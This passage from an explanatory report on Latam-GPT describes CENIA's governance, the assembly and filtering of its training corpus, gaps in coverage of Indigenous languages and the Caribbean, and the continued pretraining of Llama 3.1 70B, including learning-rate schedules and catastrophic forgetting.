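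There is much less information about how decisions on Latam-GPT itself are made. In the annual report, CENIA explains what the three working groups do, but not who leads them, how an institution joins or who settles disagreements. The report doesn't mention a regional council. Two days after the launch, Access Partnership still listed basic governance questions as open, including who would maintain the model and how the partners would decide on updates.

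In practice, CENIA appears to make the important decisions. It wrote in the annual report that Latam-GPT follows the strategy of its AI index, for which it coordinated contributors in 19 countries for the 2024 edition. It also hoped that the model would establish it as the region's leading centre for this kind of work. That ambition is reasonable, but a university in Argentina or Uruguay may not share it.

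CENIA also apparently did not need its partners' signatures for the Microsoft agreement, though it may have consulted them first. TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026) names two signatories: Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, and Soto for CENIA.

US technology companies have clearer ways to advise CENIA than most of its Latin American partners. According to the 2024 report, four of the five members of its international advisory committee had posts at Google, IBM or Amazon. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will now directly advise CENIA on its technical plan. Neither the committee nor the lab has a vote, and the committee meets only once a year to discuss the centre as a whole. Still, the published structure gives the National University of Córdoba no similar advisory role.

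There is a good argument for keeping control in one place. Rivero recalls the fibre-optic network that UNASUR, a bloc of South American governments, announced in 2009 to make the region's internet traffic less dependent on routes through the United States. Political disagreements and a lack of money held it back, and it was never built. CENIA, by contrast, released a first version of Latam-GPT without needing a dozen governments to agree on every step. But this also makes the project rely heavily on CENIA and on Chile's politics.

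### A new government and a new director

Those politics changed a month after the launch, when Boric left office in March 2026. By August, decrees in the Diario Oficial (2026), Chile's government gazette, carried the name of President José Antonio Kast. Latin America Reports had described Latam-GPT as one of the most ambitious projects of Boric's administration. A project that benefits from its association with a sitting president can suffer from it once he leaves office.

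In its handover report, the outgoing MinCiencia called for continuity in AI policy so that the skills and institutions built up since 2022 would not be lost. The advice was not binding, and it is unclear what the new government has decided about Latam-GPT. Its science minister signed an agreement with OpenAI in November to train civil servants, according to CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo para capacitar a funcionarios* (2026), but the ministry could still support CENIA. The ANID grant may matter more, because its original term ended in 2025 and CENIA needed a renewal or a replacement around the time the government changed.

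CENIA also changed its director. *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (Zecchetto, 2026), published in the business newspaper Diario Financiero on 30 October 2026, presented Pablo Barceló as the new head. On the same day, TEKIOS described Soto as CENIA's executive director in its story on the Microsoft memorandum. Soto may have signed the memorandum before he handed over, or the story, an AI-assisted summary of another site's report, may have given an outdated title.

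Barceló was one of two principal investigators for CENIA's work on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, and the registry lists both him and Soto as board members. Because he comes from inside CENIA, his appointment doesn't suggest that it wanted to abandon Soto's approach.

Barceló's plans include a new version of Latam-GPT and a network of regional centres to share AI capacity, Zecchetto reports. He also wants to put servers with graphics processors, the chips used to train models, in the innovation centre of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, where CENIA has an office. Another project is a venture studio, an organisation that sets up and develops new companies. It could produce some of the applications that Latam-GPT still lacks.

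The network of centres could give partners outside Chile a formal role in Latam-GPT, which they do not have under CENIA's published structure. They would gain that role if the centres also helped to choose the training text and decide when a version is ready. If the centres share only computers and training, CENIA will remain in charge.

Barceló's next deadlines both fall in February 2027, when the Microsoft credits run out and the board's five-year term ends, counting from its election in February 2022.

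## The training text: where it came from and whom it represents

The partners' most important contribution to Latam-GPT was text, because any information about the region that the model contains and Llama didn't must come from the material CENIA added. The training text, or corpus, for version 1.0 is called LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 and has about 297 billion tokens.

The project gathered far more of this text from the web than from its partners. CENIA's staff usually describe it as text that local institutions agreed to share, which is true of part of it. The team did not publish the proportions with version 1.0. In the model card on Hugging Face, it promised a data catalogue and a technical report "soon".

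The fullest account is a case study of the project in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). Because CENIA leads work on the index, the case study is largely the project's description of itself. It describes partnerships in detail but is vague about processing.

### Permission and copyright

CENIA has to ask for documents such as court decisions, which Brookings listed among the project's sources. Soto and colleagues describe the team going "door to door", starting with organisations that CENIA already knew, such as Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, the council of Chilean university rectors and three Mexican research centres. The team had hoped for 100 gigabytes of text and received more than 900.

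By the time of the case study, Latam-GPT's developers had signed agreements with more than 40 institutions and individuals in 12 countries, ten of them in Latin America. Florez had also presented the project to a committee of Peru's Congress to obtain data from the country's institutions.

The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025) lists newsrooms and Indigenous communities among the contributors, and oral histories recorded on paper among the documents. Alexandra García, who heads data and partnerships for Latam-GPT, told the programme that the team had explicit permission to use all its data.

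This can't be true of the web text. One dataset that the team published, *RedPajama's High Quality Spanish subset*, contains nearly 129 million Spanish web documents from 84 snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public copy of a large part of the web. Common Crawl's software copies pages automatically, and nobody asked each newspaper or blogger whether CENIA could use their pages. The team gives an email address for complaints and warns that US and Latin American law may differ. García may have meant only the partners' documents.

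Even a partner's consent does not always settle copyright. A court can usually share its own rulings, but a library that has a copy of a 1980s novel seldom owns the copyright, so the author or the author's heirs may still object.

Patricia Díaz, a lawyer who heads the Uruguayan research group Datysoc, advises the project on such matters. In the case study, she describes the region's copyright laws as limited and uncertain, with a few exceptions such as Cuba's, and mentions international efforts to find ways to pay rights holders fairly. She suggests that building on a database already released under an open licence is one way to reduce the risk. Her example is most likely the RedPajama subset, which the US company Together first compiled and offered under such a licence. But a company that compiles web pages can't normally waive the rights of the people who wrote them.

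The team has described its agreements with partners only in general terms. CENIA intends to release the corpus, so it matters whether partners allowed it to publish their documents or only to train on them. If a partner later changed its mind, CENIA could delete the files, but it has no simple way to remove their influence from weights it has already trained.

### Turning documents into clean text

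Once CENIA has the ruling, software has to turn it into plain text. Data Observatory did much of the processing. Its executive director, Rodrigo Roa, says in the case study that the organization handled more than a billion documents and helped design the systems that clean, classify and select them.

If the ruling is a scan, a program must first recognise the letters. Recognition errors are common in old or faded documents, and a model trained on text that repeatedly contains *Chi11án*, with two ones, learns less about Chillán. The team has not documented which tools it used for this step or how many errors they made, which is a large omission for a project that relies on libraries and archives.

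The same ruling may also be on the court's website, in a legal database and in several Common Crawl snapshots. Each extra copy gives it more influence in training and makes the model more likely to reproduce it word for word. Exact copies are easier to find than near-copies, such as the same ruling under a different letterhead. Developers usually look for near-copies by measuring how many short word sequences two documents share. The case study mentions removing duplicates but doesn't describe the method or state whether the team compared partners' documents with the web pages.

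The training text can include personal data, such as a tenant's name, address and identity number in an eviction ruling. According to Soto and colleagues, an interdisciplinary team removes or alters such details so that readers can't identify the person. This is hard to do well in a corpus about a region's people and history, because the software should delete the tenant's name but keep Gabriela Mistral's. If it deletes too many names, it removes those of local politicians and musicians the model is supposed to cover. The team has not released an error rate.

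It also sorts documents by country and subject. A separate ethics group checks for offensive content and bias, and for compliance with contributors' terms.

### How the published filter picks web pages

CENIA's best documentation covers quality scoring, at least for Spanish web pages. CENIA applied the method behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used English dataset, to find the pages with the most educational value.

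The team had Llama 3.1 70B grade only 550,000 samples, because running such a large model on the whole collection would have been very expensive. It then trained a much smaller model, a classifier, to predict Llama's grade from the text of a page. The classifier scored every page in the Spanish part of RedPajama from 0 to 5. The published dataset contains the pages that scored at least 2.5, about 234 for every page Llama graded.

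Filtering for educational quality is a sensible way to remove spam, product listings and broken pages. But a page that explains the causes of the War of the Pacific will probably score higher than a forum where Chileans argue about football in slang, and Kawasaki's vocabulary tests suggested that models lack that kind of informal Chilean text. The filter should help Latam-GPT with history but may make its Spanish more formal.

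The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, is the model that CENIA was trying to improve, and it may underrate a page on a local festival that it knows nothing about. The team's description does not mention any human check on the grades. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), by contrast, used people's ratings of documents' educational value to select a language model as the judge for a similar multilingual filter.

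The filter also doesn't consider where a page comes from. It scores a page from Madrid the same way as one from Managua, which produces a better Spanish dataset but not necessarily a more Latin American one. The team has not documented whether it applied the filter to Portuguese pages or to partners' documents. The Buenos Aires ruling could easily fail as educational material, even if it is carefully written.

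### Measuring how predictable a text is

The project's other published tool is Wayra, the small model that estimates perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty from pretraining:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a language model gave to the *i*th token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. For a text of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the perplexity is about 14, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

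Calculating perplexity for hundreds of millions of documents takes a long time, even with a fairly small language model. Wayra's developers therefore trained it to predict the perplexity that a one-billion-parameter Llama model would assign. *WayraPPL* reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between Wayra's predictions and the Llama model's scores, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order. Wayra takes 0.94 days to process 100 million documents, compared with 10.3 days for the larger model. At that speed, it could process the whole high-quality Spanish subset in about 30 hours.

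On the page for Latam-GPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*, the developers suggest using it to remove low-quality documents and to order training examples by difficulty. A badly scanned page has high perplexity, but so does a page full of Chilean slang, because those words were rare in Llama's training text. A filter that removed every document above some perplexity limit would discard both pages. If the team only reordered the documents, the slang stayed in. Florez mentions only the ordering in the slides, and the team has not documented whether it also used Wayra to remove text from the final corpus.

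Wayra also processes at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page. The average document in the Spanish subset is over four times as long. Unless someone splits a long ruling into pieces, Wayra will assess only its opening page, which may contain little more than the names of the judges and the parties.

### Synthetic text and the final mix

IntelliNews reported that the training data included synthetic, or machine-generated, datasets made to fill gaps in the available information. In his slides, Florez presents synthetic text and targeted collection as a way to address how rarely Latin American names and dialect words appear on the web.

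To produce synthetic text, a language model could rewrite an article about the siege of Chillán as a summary, a school quiz and a conversation between two students. The name Chillán would then appear in many more sentences, which may make the facts connected with it easier for Latam-GPT to learn, even though the rewrites add no new facts.

The method is riskier when there is no source article. A language model can't supply a historical record that nobody has written down, and text generated to fill the gap may well repeat the errors and stereotypes that Latam-GPT is meant to correct. The team has not documented which model generated the synthetic text, how much there is, whether it was based on real documents or whether anyone checked it.

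The last step is deciding how much of each kind of text the model reads. The team prepared a large general mix and a smaller, higher-quality one for the end of training, but has not published the share of each language, country or type of source in either. It also wanted to include code in the programming language Python. Álvaro Soto, then CENIA's director, argued that models learn to reason better from languages with a logical structure.

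### How 8 terabytes became 297 billion tokens

The published figures for the size of the training text look contradictory, mostly because they measure different things. The best known is 8 terabytes, or 8 trillion bytes. A token of Spanish takes up about four bytes, so this much plain text would hold some 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as the final corpus. The 8 terabytes must therefore be all the text the project collected, most of which it left out of version 1.0. AFP's launch report in SpaceDaily misleadingly described the model as trained on more than 8 terabytes.

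The press has also reported a figure of 230 billion words. This fits the final corpus well because it works out to about 1.3 tokens per word, a plausible ratio for Spanish and Portuguese.

In 2025, WIRED reported a total of 2.6 million documents. This count almost certainly refers mainly to partners' documents. If it covered the whole 8 terabytes, the average document would be 3 megabytes, or around 1,500 pages. If it covered only the 900 gigabytes from partners, the average would be about 170 pages, roughly the length of a thesis. Web pages are also far more numerous, since the Spanish subset alone has about 50 times as many documents.

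Context reported in 2025 that the first version included around 70 billion tokens. This figure may reflect an early plan or a confusion with the model's 70 billion parameters. García gives a total of 4.5 trillion tokens for all the text the project had gathered, including web data. That much text would take up about 18 terabytes, so the 8 terabytes may be a compressed size or exclude some of the web data.

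García also says that about 200 billion of those 4.5 trillion tokens came from partnerships, which agrees with the figure of 900 gigabytes. Partners therefore supplied only about 4% of the text available to the project.

The partners' share of the final corpus could be much higher. If the team kept all 200 billion partner tokens after cleaning and trained the model on each once, they would make up 67% of the 297 billion. If the team instead sampled from each source in proportion to its size, the partners' share would be about 13 billion tokens, still only 4%. The true share is probably in between, because the team wanted regional text and had little reason to discard most of it. Karmim and colleagues write that a significant portion came directly from countries in the region, but give no percentage.

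The high-quality Spanish subset is 1.2 terabytes, or about 300 billion tokens, and could have filled the whole corpus without any documents from partners.

The makeup of the corpus matters a great deal to the project's main argument. Florez says much of the material is not on the public web and has not been used in other language models. If most of the corpus is like this, CENIA has given the model knowledge that a US company could not easily obtain. But if most of it is Common Crawl, CENIA mainly trained Llama on a better selection of the kind of text it had already been trained on. The promised catalogue could settle this by showing how much of the text came from each source.

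### Which countries are in the corpus

WIRED also gave document counts for the largest contributors. The table compares these counts with approximate populations. The last row shows the rest of the 2.6 million documents, divided among the other 18 countries and territories in the model card.

| | Documents | Share of documents | Share of population | Documents per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
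| Brazil | 685,000 | 26% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Mexico | 385,000 | 15% | 19% | 2.9 |
| Spain | 325,000 | 12% | 7% | 6.6 |
| Others | about 1.2 million | 47% | 43% | about 4 |

According to Context, Brazil and Mexico contributed most of the material, but on these figures they contributed 41%, less than their share of the population. The other countries contributed slightly more than their share of the population, though a few of them may account for most of the documents.

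Spain has about twice as many documents per person as Brazil or Mexico. This is odd for a project meant to correct the treatment of Latin America, especially since all nine models in Karmim and colleagues' test already did better on Spain. Some of the documents from Spain may be about Latin America, since Spain's libraries and archives hold much colonial history. The team does not list Spain among the countries that version 1.0 covers, so it may have left these documents out of the final corpus or not counted Spain as part of the region.

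These figures are a rough guide at best. A document can be a two-page decree or a 600-page history, and the counts probably exclude most of the web text. They also date from before the team settled on the final mix.

The 20 places in the model card are Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Puerto Rico, Uruguay and Venezuela. Haiti is missing, although it has more people than most of the countries on the list. This is probably because Haitians speak Haitian Creole and French, and version 1.0 supports neither.

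The English-speaking Caribbean, including Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados, Guyana and Belize, is missing from the training text, even though English is one of the model's three supported languages. CENIA also had contacts in the region, since its AI index covers Jamaica and lists an academic from the University of the West Indies among its collaborators. In the model card, the team still presents Latam-GPT as a model from "Latin America and the Caribbean", although Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico are the only parts of the Caribbean represented.

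A country can also be on the list while many of its people are missing from the text. Courts, universities and libraries mostly hold documents written by well-educated people. A street vendor in Lima may appear in a ruling about unlicensed stalls, but in a judge's words. Ulises Mejías, who studies digital inequality at the State University of New York, warned in The World that even a regional project risks erasing communities with little presence in the media or academia. The questions that ordinary users typed into Copuchat do little to fill the gap, because the team used them for a benchmark.

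### Indigenous languages

Accounts of Latam-GPT disagree about whether its corpus contains Indigenous languages. Brookings wrote in 2025 that it did, and Vladimir Araujo also mentions Indigenous languages among the training text in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. But AFP reported at the launch that the developers only planned to add such material, and Marca Chile described adding it gradually. The project has promised Mapudungun (the language of the Mapuche), Rapa Nui and Guaraní for later versions.

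According to the model card, version 1.0 supports Spanish, Portuguese and English, and the team does not treat performance in other languages as a primary goal. The training text includes material about Indigenous peoples, but a Spanish article about Mapuche customs will teach the model hardly any Mapudungun. Some text in Indigenous languages probably entered the corpus through dictionaries, quotations and bilingual documents, which would make both sets of accounts partly right.

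The Inter-American Development Bank's evaluation gives some idea of what to expect from a model trained on so little text in a language. Its researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-3 and Llama 3 to do everyday tasks in Indigenous languages, such as writing an article, drafting a message or summarising a text. Only 54% of the answers even looked correct. In 35%, the model replied in another language, and in the other 11% it mixed languages or repeated itself in a loop.

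The answers that looked correct were a fifth to a quarter as long as those in Spanish. On scales where Spanish is 10, the models averaged 2.4 for expression, 2.3 for understanding the request and 2.1 for use of Indigenous cultural references. In K'iche', a Mayan language, they scored about 0.4 for both expression and understanding.

These results are from 2024 models, and newer ones probably do better. The test may also have been too harsh, because the researchers machine-translated the questions, and a model could fail because the Aymara was poor. Still, replying in the wrong language a third of the time is a very basic failure, and bad translations are unlikely to account for all of it.

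These scores reflect a severe shortage of written text. Spanish makes up 4.62% of Common Crawl, while Guaraní, the best represented of the Indigenous languages the Bank examined, makes up 0.0008%. If Guaraní had the same share of Latam-GPT's corpus, it would have about 2.4 million tokens, or about a couple of dozen novels. The models' performance had a 91% correlation with the amount of text on Wikipedia in each language, but the evaluation covered only a handful of languages.

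The shortage partly reflects where people write. Quechua has nearly ten times as many speakers as Basque but only about one sixtieth of its web content. On the social network X, though, Quechua speakers publish two and a half times as many posts as Basque speakers. Web crawls miss much of this writing. Search engines and language detectors also often fail to find or recognise the Quechua pages that do exist. The RedPajama subset starts from pages already classified as Spanish, so it leaves out pages identified as Quechua or another Indigenous language.

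Grammar is another difficulty. In Quechua, *wasiykunapi* means "in my houses", with separate endings for "my", for the plural and for "in". Software trained to split text mainly on English and other European languages will probably cut such a word into pieces that do not match these endings. The model then needs more examples to learn the pattern, but it has far fewer.

More text and better tests would both help. Latin America has hundreds of Indigenous languages, but the regional ranking *La Leaderboard* (2025) does not yet evaluate models in any of them. If CENIA adds Guaraní to a later version, it will need fluent speakers to judge the results. About a quarter of Indigenous-language speakers can't read or write, according to a Unicef figure that the Bank cites. A text-only model is of little direct use to them, so CENIA may also need to look beyond text.

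CENIA's most concrete work on an Indigenous language is a translator it built with the local community on Rapa Nui (Easter Island), separately from Latam-GPT. Jackeline Rapu, who leads the Rapa Nui Language Academy, told Context that the Rapa Nui language has very few fluent speakers, and that the resulting digital repository supports revitalisation work and helps young people reconnect with the language.

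*Resignificando la tecnología para las lenguas indígenas* (Fernández Sabido and Peniche Sabido, 2025) gives some support to this way of working. It reviews technologies for revitalising Indigenous languages and finds that those brought in from outside often had the opposite of the intended effect, unlike those that communities developed themselves. Adding Guaraní to Latam-GPT could be either kind of project, depending on whether Guaraní speakers help to choose the texts and decide what counts as a good answer.

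Consent is also harder to get for a language than for a library. The Rapa Nui academy can agree to share its own recordings, but no single organisation can agree on behalf of seven million Quechua speakers in several countries. CENIA and its technical partners follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These rules are useful to researchers but do not give a community the right to refuse a particular use.

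That right is difficult to protect with an open model. Once CENIA has trained the model on a community's stories and released the weights, a company on another continent can download the weights and build a product without asking anyone on Rapa Nui. A separate translator carries less of this risk, because the community can agree to that one use and keep its stories out of the larger model.

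## How Llama 3.1 was retrained on Latin American text

CENIA's team trained Llama 3.1 70B on this corpus and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Florez's slides are the best account of the first stage and include a training recipe, some trial runs and one discouraging test result. Much less is public about the fine-tuning, and the technical report promised in the model card had still not been published in July 2026.

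### Why the team adapted an existing model

The main reason for retraining Llama instead of training a new model was cost. Florez estimates that training a 70B model from random weights on two trillion tokens would take 6.7 times as much computation as continuing Llama's training on 300 billion. All of this saving comes from using fewer tokens, because processing a token takes the same amount of computation whatever the starting weights.

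The estimate understates what CENIA gained from Llama. A new model trained on two trillion tokens would have had less than a seventh of the data used in Llama's original pretraining, and would probably have been much weaker on every subject except Latin America.

CENIA also had too little text of the quality it wanted. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb named after a DeepMind model, a new model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion for a 70B model. The project had gathered more than that only if you count web pages it later left out. Soto and colleagues compare the 300 billion tokens planned for version 1.0 with the roughly 300 billion used for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but GPT-3 was trained from scratch rather than from an existing model.

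The project was also a way to learn. Carlos Aspillaga told Context in 2025 that it was still feasible to "adopt and adapt existing techniques", but might not be in five years. Adapting Llama gave the engineers practice in preparing data and running a very large training job, but much less in designing a model or training one from scratch, which they would need if they wanted to stop relying on a foreign base model.

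Other teams had already shown that the approach could work. *Latxa* (2024) describes a family of Basque models, in three sizes up to 70B, made by continuing to pretrain Llama 2. Poro 2, a Finnish model, started from the same Llama 3.1 70B base as Latam-GPT. AMD's *Continued Pretraining* reports that it became substantially better at Finnish than Meta's own tuned Llama and remained solid in English. The closest to Latam-GPT in scale is Llama 3.3 Swallow, a 70B model that the Institute of Science Tokyo trained on 314 billion mainly Japanese tokens. ZenML's *Training a 70B Japanese Large Language Model with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) reports that it beat GPT-4o-mini on Japanese benchmarks.

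These projects had an easier task, though. Llama was fairly weak in Basque and Finnish, so new text could improve its overall command of both languages. It already wrote good Spanish and Portuguese, so Latam-GPT had to improve mostly by learning thousands of separate facts and regional words. That is harder because learning about one Peruvian dish does little to help a model learn about another.

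In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that the base model also limits how capable an adapted model can become, and that good regional text can't make a 2024 Llama match a model pretrained with 2026 methods. Llama 3.1 was almost two years old when Latam-GPT 1.0 came out. The team has not explained why it stayed with that model, but changing the base late in the project would have meant repeating the training and many of the trials.

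Every weight in Latam-GPT started from the value Meta had given it in Llama, so the model is less independent of Llama than Brookings suggested. Brookings called the project a "middle path" that did not rely purely on adaptation, because it trained on regional data while using a multilingual architecture. But Llama's ability to handle several languages is also in its weights, not in its architecture, which would work equally well for a model trained on only one language.

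### From 50 to 70 billion parameters

Latam-GPT was first announced as a smaller model. In February 2025, InfoQ's *Latin America Launches Latam-GPT to Improve AI Cultural Relevance* reported that it had 50 billion parameters and compared it to GPT-3.5. By September, La Nación's *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* put the number between 50 and 70 billion. Soto and colleagues wrote that the version then in training had 70 billion, though Brookings still reported about 50 billion in November.

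The choice of base model probably explains the change. Microsoft's catalogue page lists Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and ordinary continued pretraining does not change that number. A plan for 50 billion suggests that the team first intended to design its own model or use a different base. Brookings describes a 50B model built on Llama 3, which most likely combines an old figure with newer information.

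LatamGPT's page on Hugging Face lists version 1.0 at 71 billion parameters. This is only rounding, since Llama 3.1 70B has about 70.6 billion.

A 70B model can store more facts than a 50B one, but it needs about 40% more computation per token, in both training and use.

### What came with Llama

Llama 3.1 70B is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in 80 successive layers. In every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. When the model continues *En 1813 los patriotas chilenos sitiaron* ("In 1813 the Chilean patriots besieged"), the last token's list can include information from *1813*, *patriotas* and *chilenos*. After the final layer, the model turns that list into probabilities for the next token.

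Latam-GPT kept this architecture. Context called it closer to "ChatGPT-2" than to GPT-4, presumably meaning GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is also a transformer, but its largest version had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison is a poor guide to what Latam-GPT can do.

Latam-GPT also kept Llama's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens from a fixed list of about 128,000, so both models split a word such as *Chillán* in the same way. A new list could have included more regional names, but each added token would have needed weights that Meta had never trained. Keeping the old tokenizer was sensible for Spanish and Portuguese, but it will be more of a handicap if CENIA adds Quechua or Guaraní.

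Llama's original training text ends in December 2023. Version 1.0 can contain information about later events, such as Boric's last two years in office, only if the material CENIA added covers them.

### How new text changes a prediction

Continued pretraining has the same objective as Meta's original training. For a text of *N* tokens, the average penalty, usually called the loss, is

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁; *θ*)

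Here *θ* stands for all the weights, which training changes to reduce *L*. Only the text is new, and *Chillán* is more often the correct next token in it.

A much simplified model shows the effect. Suppose it can complete the sentence about the Chilean patriots with only three cities, each of them a single token. The model calculates a score for each city and makes its probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. To lower the penalty, training raises the correct city's score by *η*(1 − *p*) and lowers each of the others by *ηp*, where *p* is that city's current probability and *η* (eta) is the size of the step. With *η* = 1, the probabilities change like this:

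| | Montevideo | Santiago | Chillán | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| After one step | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| After two steps | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

After two examples, the model now gives the right answer the highest probability. In real training, the program adjusts the weights that produce the scores, and by much smaller amounts. With *η* = 0.1, one step would raise Chillán's probability only from 0.10 to 0.11.

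As Chillán becomes more probable, the other cities become less probable. That is correct for this sentence, but another patriot army was besieging Montevideo in the same year. The model uses some of the same weights for the Chilean and Uruguayan answers, so it may now get the Uruguayan one wrong unless the training text also covers it.

### Two phases of continued pretraining

Florez's recipe trains the model in two phases, first on about 240 billion tokens of a "general blend" and then on about 60 billion tokens of high-quality text and question-and-answer material. The total is within about 1% of the 297 billion tokens in the final corpus, so the team probably followed this plan closely.

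The general blend comes first because, according to another part of the slides, training on text similar to the original pretraining data prevents catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A model will change more if its training switches abruptly to Peruvian congressional records alone than if those records are mixed with encyclopedias, science and ordinary web pages.

But the closer the blend is to Llama's original data, the less new regional material it contains. If a third of the blend is about Latin America, for example, the first phase included only 80 billion regional tokens.

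Question-and-answer text helps a model use facts from its training text. A model trained on several instances of *los patriotas sitiaron Chillán* may still fail on "Which city did the patriots besiege?", because the question reverses the order and uses different words. Pairing questions with answers trains it to retrieve the fact in either direction. Such text could also raise benchmark scores without adding knowledge, since most benchmarks consist of questions. When the corpus catalogue appears, outsiders should check whether any of this text overlaps with CENIA's benchmarks.

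### The learning rate

The learning rate, *η* in the example above, controls how much the weights change at each step. In the simplest method, the program calculates a gradient *g* for each weight *w*, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if *w* increased. It then replaces *w* with *w* − *ηg*. If *g* is 2 and *η* is 10⁻⁴, the weight falls by 0.0002. Training programs for large models use a more complicated rule, but *η* has the same role.

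A high rate lets the model learn quickly and also overwrites more of what is already there. Developers therefore usually lower it during training, so that the model makes large changes early and small corrections at the end. The slides use cosine decay, in which the rate follows half a wave of the cosine function:

*η*(*t*) = *η*_end + ½(*η*_start − *η*_end)(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

Here *t* is the number of steps so far and *T* the total. If the rate ends at zero, it is at 85% of its starting value a quarter of the way through training, and at 50% halfway.

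With a single cosine curve over both phases, the learning rate would fall to less than 10% of its peak by the 80% mark, where the second phase begins. The last 60 billion tokens would then have very little influence. They are 20% of the text, but would account for only 1.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps. The slide on the schedule includes a figure of 125%, which may mean that the team raised the rate by a quarter at some point to compensate.

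The learning rate the team used for version 1.0 is unclear. Florez gives a peak of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for Llama's original pretraining and has the new schedule end at zero. Between those values, he lists two options, 1 × 10⁻⁷ ("moderate") and 3 × 10⁻⁷ ("higher"). Both are far below the rates in his own trial runs and hard to reconcile with another of his slides, which recommends a high initial rate with cosine decay and no warm-up.

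Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually over the first steps to avoid an abrupt change. *Latxa* did use it. The rate rose to 10⁻⁴ over 500 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 3% of that peak. The training run was short, at 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

According to the slides, Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 3.75 million steps, or four million tokens per step. At that step size, Latam-GPT's continued pretraining would take 75,000 steps, including 15,000 in the second phase.

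### What the model forgot in a trial

The team measured catastrophic forgetting in its own work. Florez reports that accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge that covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to US history.

This is a serious loss. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The model's margin over guessing fell from 48 points to 38, a drop of about a fifth, and it made over a third more mistakes.

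The result probably does not describe version 1.0, because the team presented it as a problem to solve. It is also unclear which model the team tested. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* gives Meta's base model a score of 79.3% on MMLU, which is six points above the trial's starting point. The team may have phrased the questions differently, used a translation or run the trial on another model.

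The problem is unlikely to be confined to English, because Araujo later tested version 1.0 in Spanish and found it well behind Meta's tuned Llama in several general subjects. If the questions in the earlier test were in the original English, part of the drop may reflect how much Spanish was in the new training text. Weaker English alone might not matter to a school in Temuco, as long as the model could still answer chemistry questions in Spanish.

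Araujo suspects that forgetting also explains the weakness of the released model. In his later post, he points out that instruction tuning usually raises scores of this kind slightly, as it did for Meta's Llama, from 79.3% to 83.6%. Because the released model's score fell instead, he argues that continued pretraining probably caused the damage.

This is plausible but far from certain. Meta tuned its model with much greater resources, and CENIA's fine-tuning may itself have done harm. Araujo calls forgetting a hypothesis and says testing it would require the unreleased weights from before fine-tuning. If the team released them, anyone with enough hardware could run the same tests before and after each stage.

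### Trial runs with science and mathematics text

Florez compares the accuracy of three further settings on MMLU and HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description. One run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, two thirds of the peak in Llama's original pretraining. The other two used rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and added replay of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) text, labelled "STEM Memory Replay" in the slides.

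A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting by more than it reduces learning. If Meta's training left a weight at its best value for the old text, moving it by a small amount *δ* raises the old text's loss by about ½*hδ*², where *h* measures how sharply that loss curves upwards around that value. The weight is not yet at its best value for the new text, so the same move lowers the new text's loss by about *gδ*, where *g* is the slope of that loss.

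If *g* = 1 and *h* = 100, a move of 0.01 lowers the new loss by 0.01 and raises the old one by 0.005. A move of 0.001 lowers the new loss by 0.001 and raises the old one by 0.00005. Making the move ten times smaller therefore cuts the learning by a factor of ten and the damage by a factor of a hundred. In a real model, billions of weights move at once and the moves may be too large for this approximation, but it shows why a team would try learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. If the moves are too small, the model learns too little about Latin America to justify the effort.

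The damage also depends on *h*, which Meta's training had already determined. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers tune pretraining to get the strongest possible base model and neglect how well its abilities survive later changes. They study three ways to reach flatter solutions, which have a smaller *h*: a training method that penalises sharp curvature, a higher learning rate during pretraining, and a shorter period of lowering that rate at the end.

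CENIA could do none of this to a model that Meta had already finished. But it could have compared several candidates by training each briefly on regional text and measuring which abilities each one lost. A base model with a slightly lower score might have been the better choice if it kept more of its abilities.

Replay works on the training text instead. If a share *r* of the tokens resembles the old text, training minimises

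(1 − *r*)*L*_new + *rL*_old

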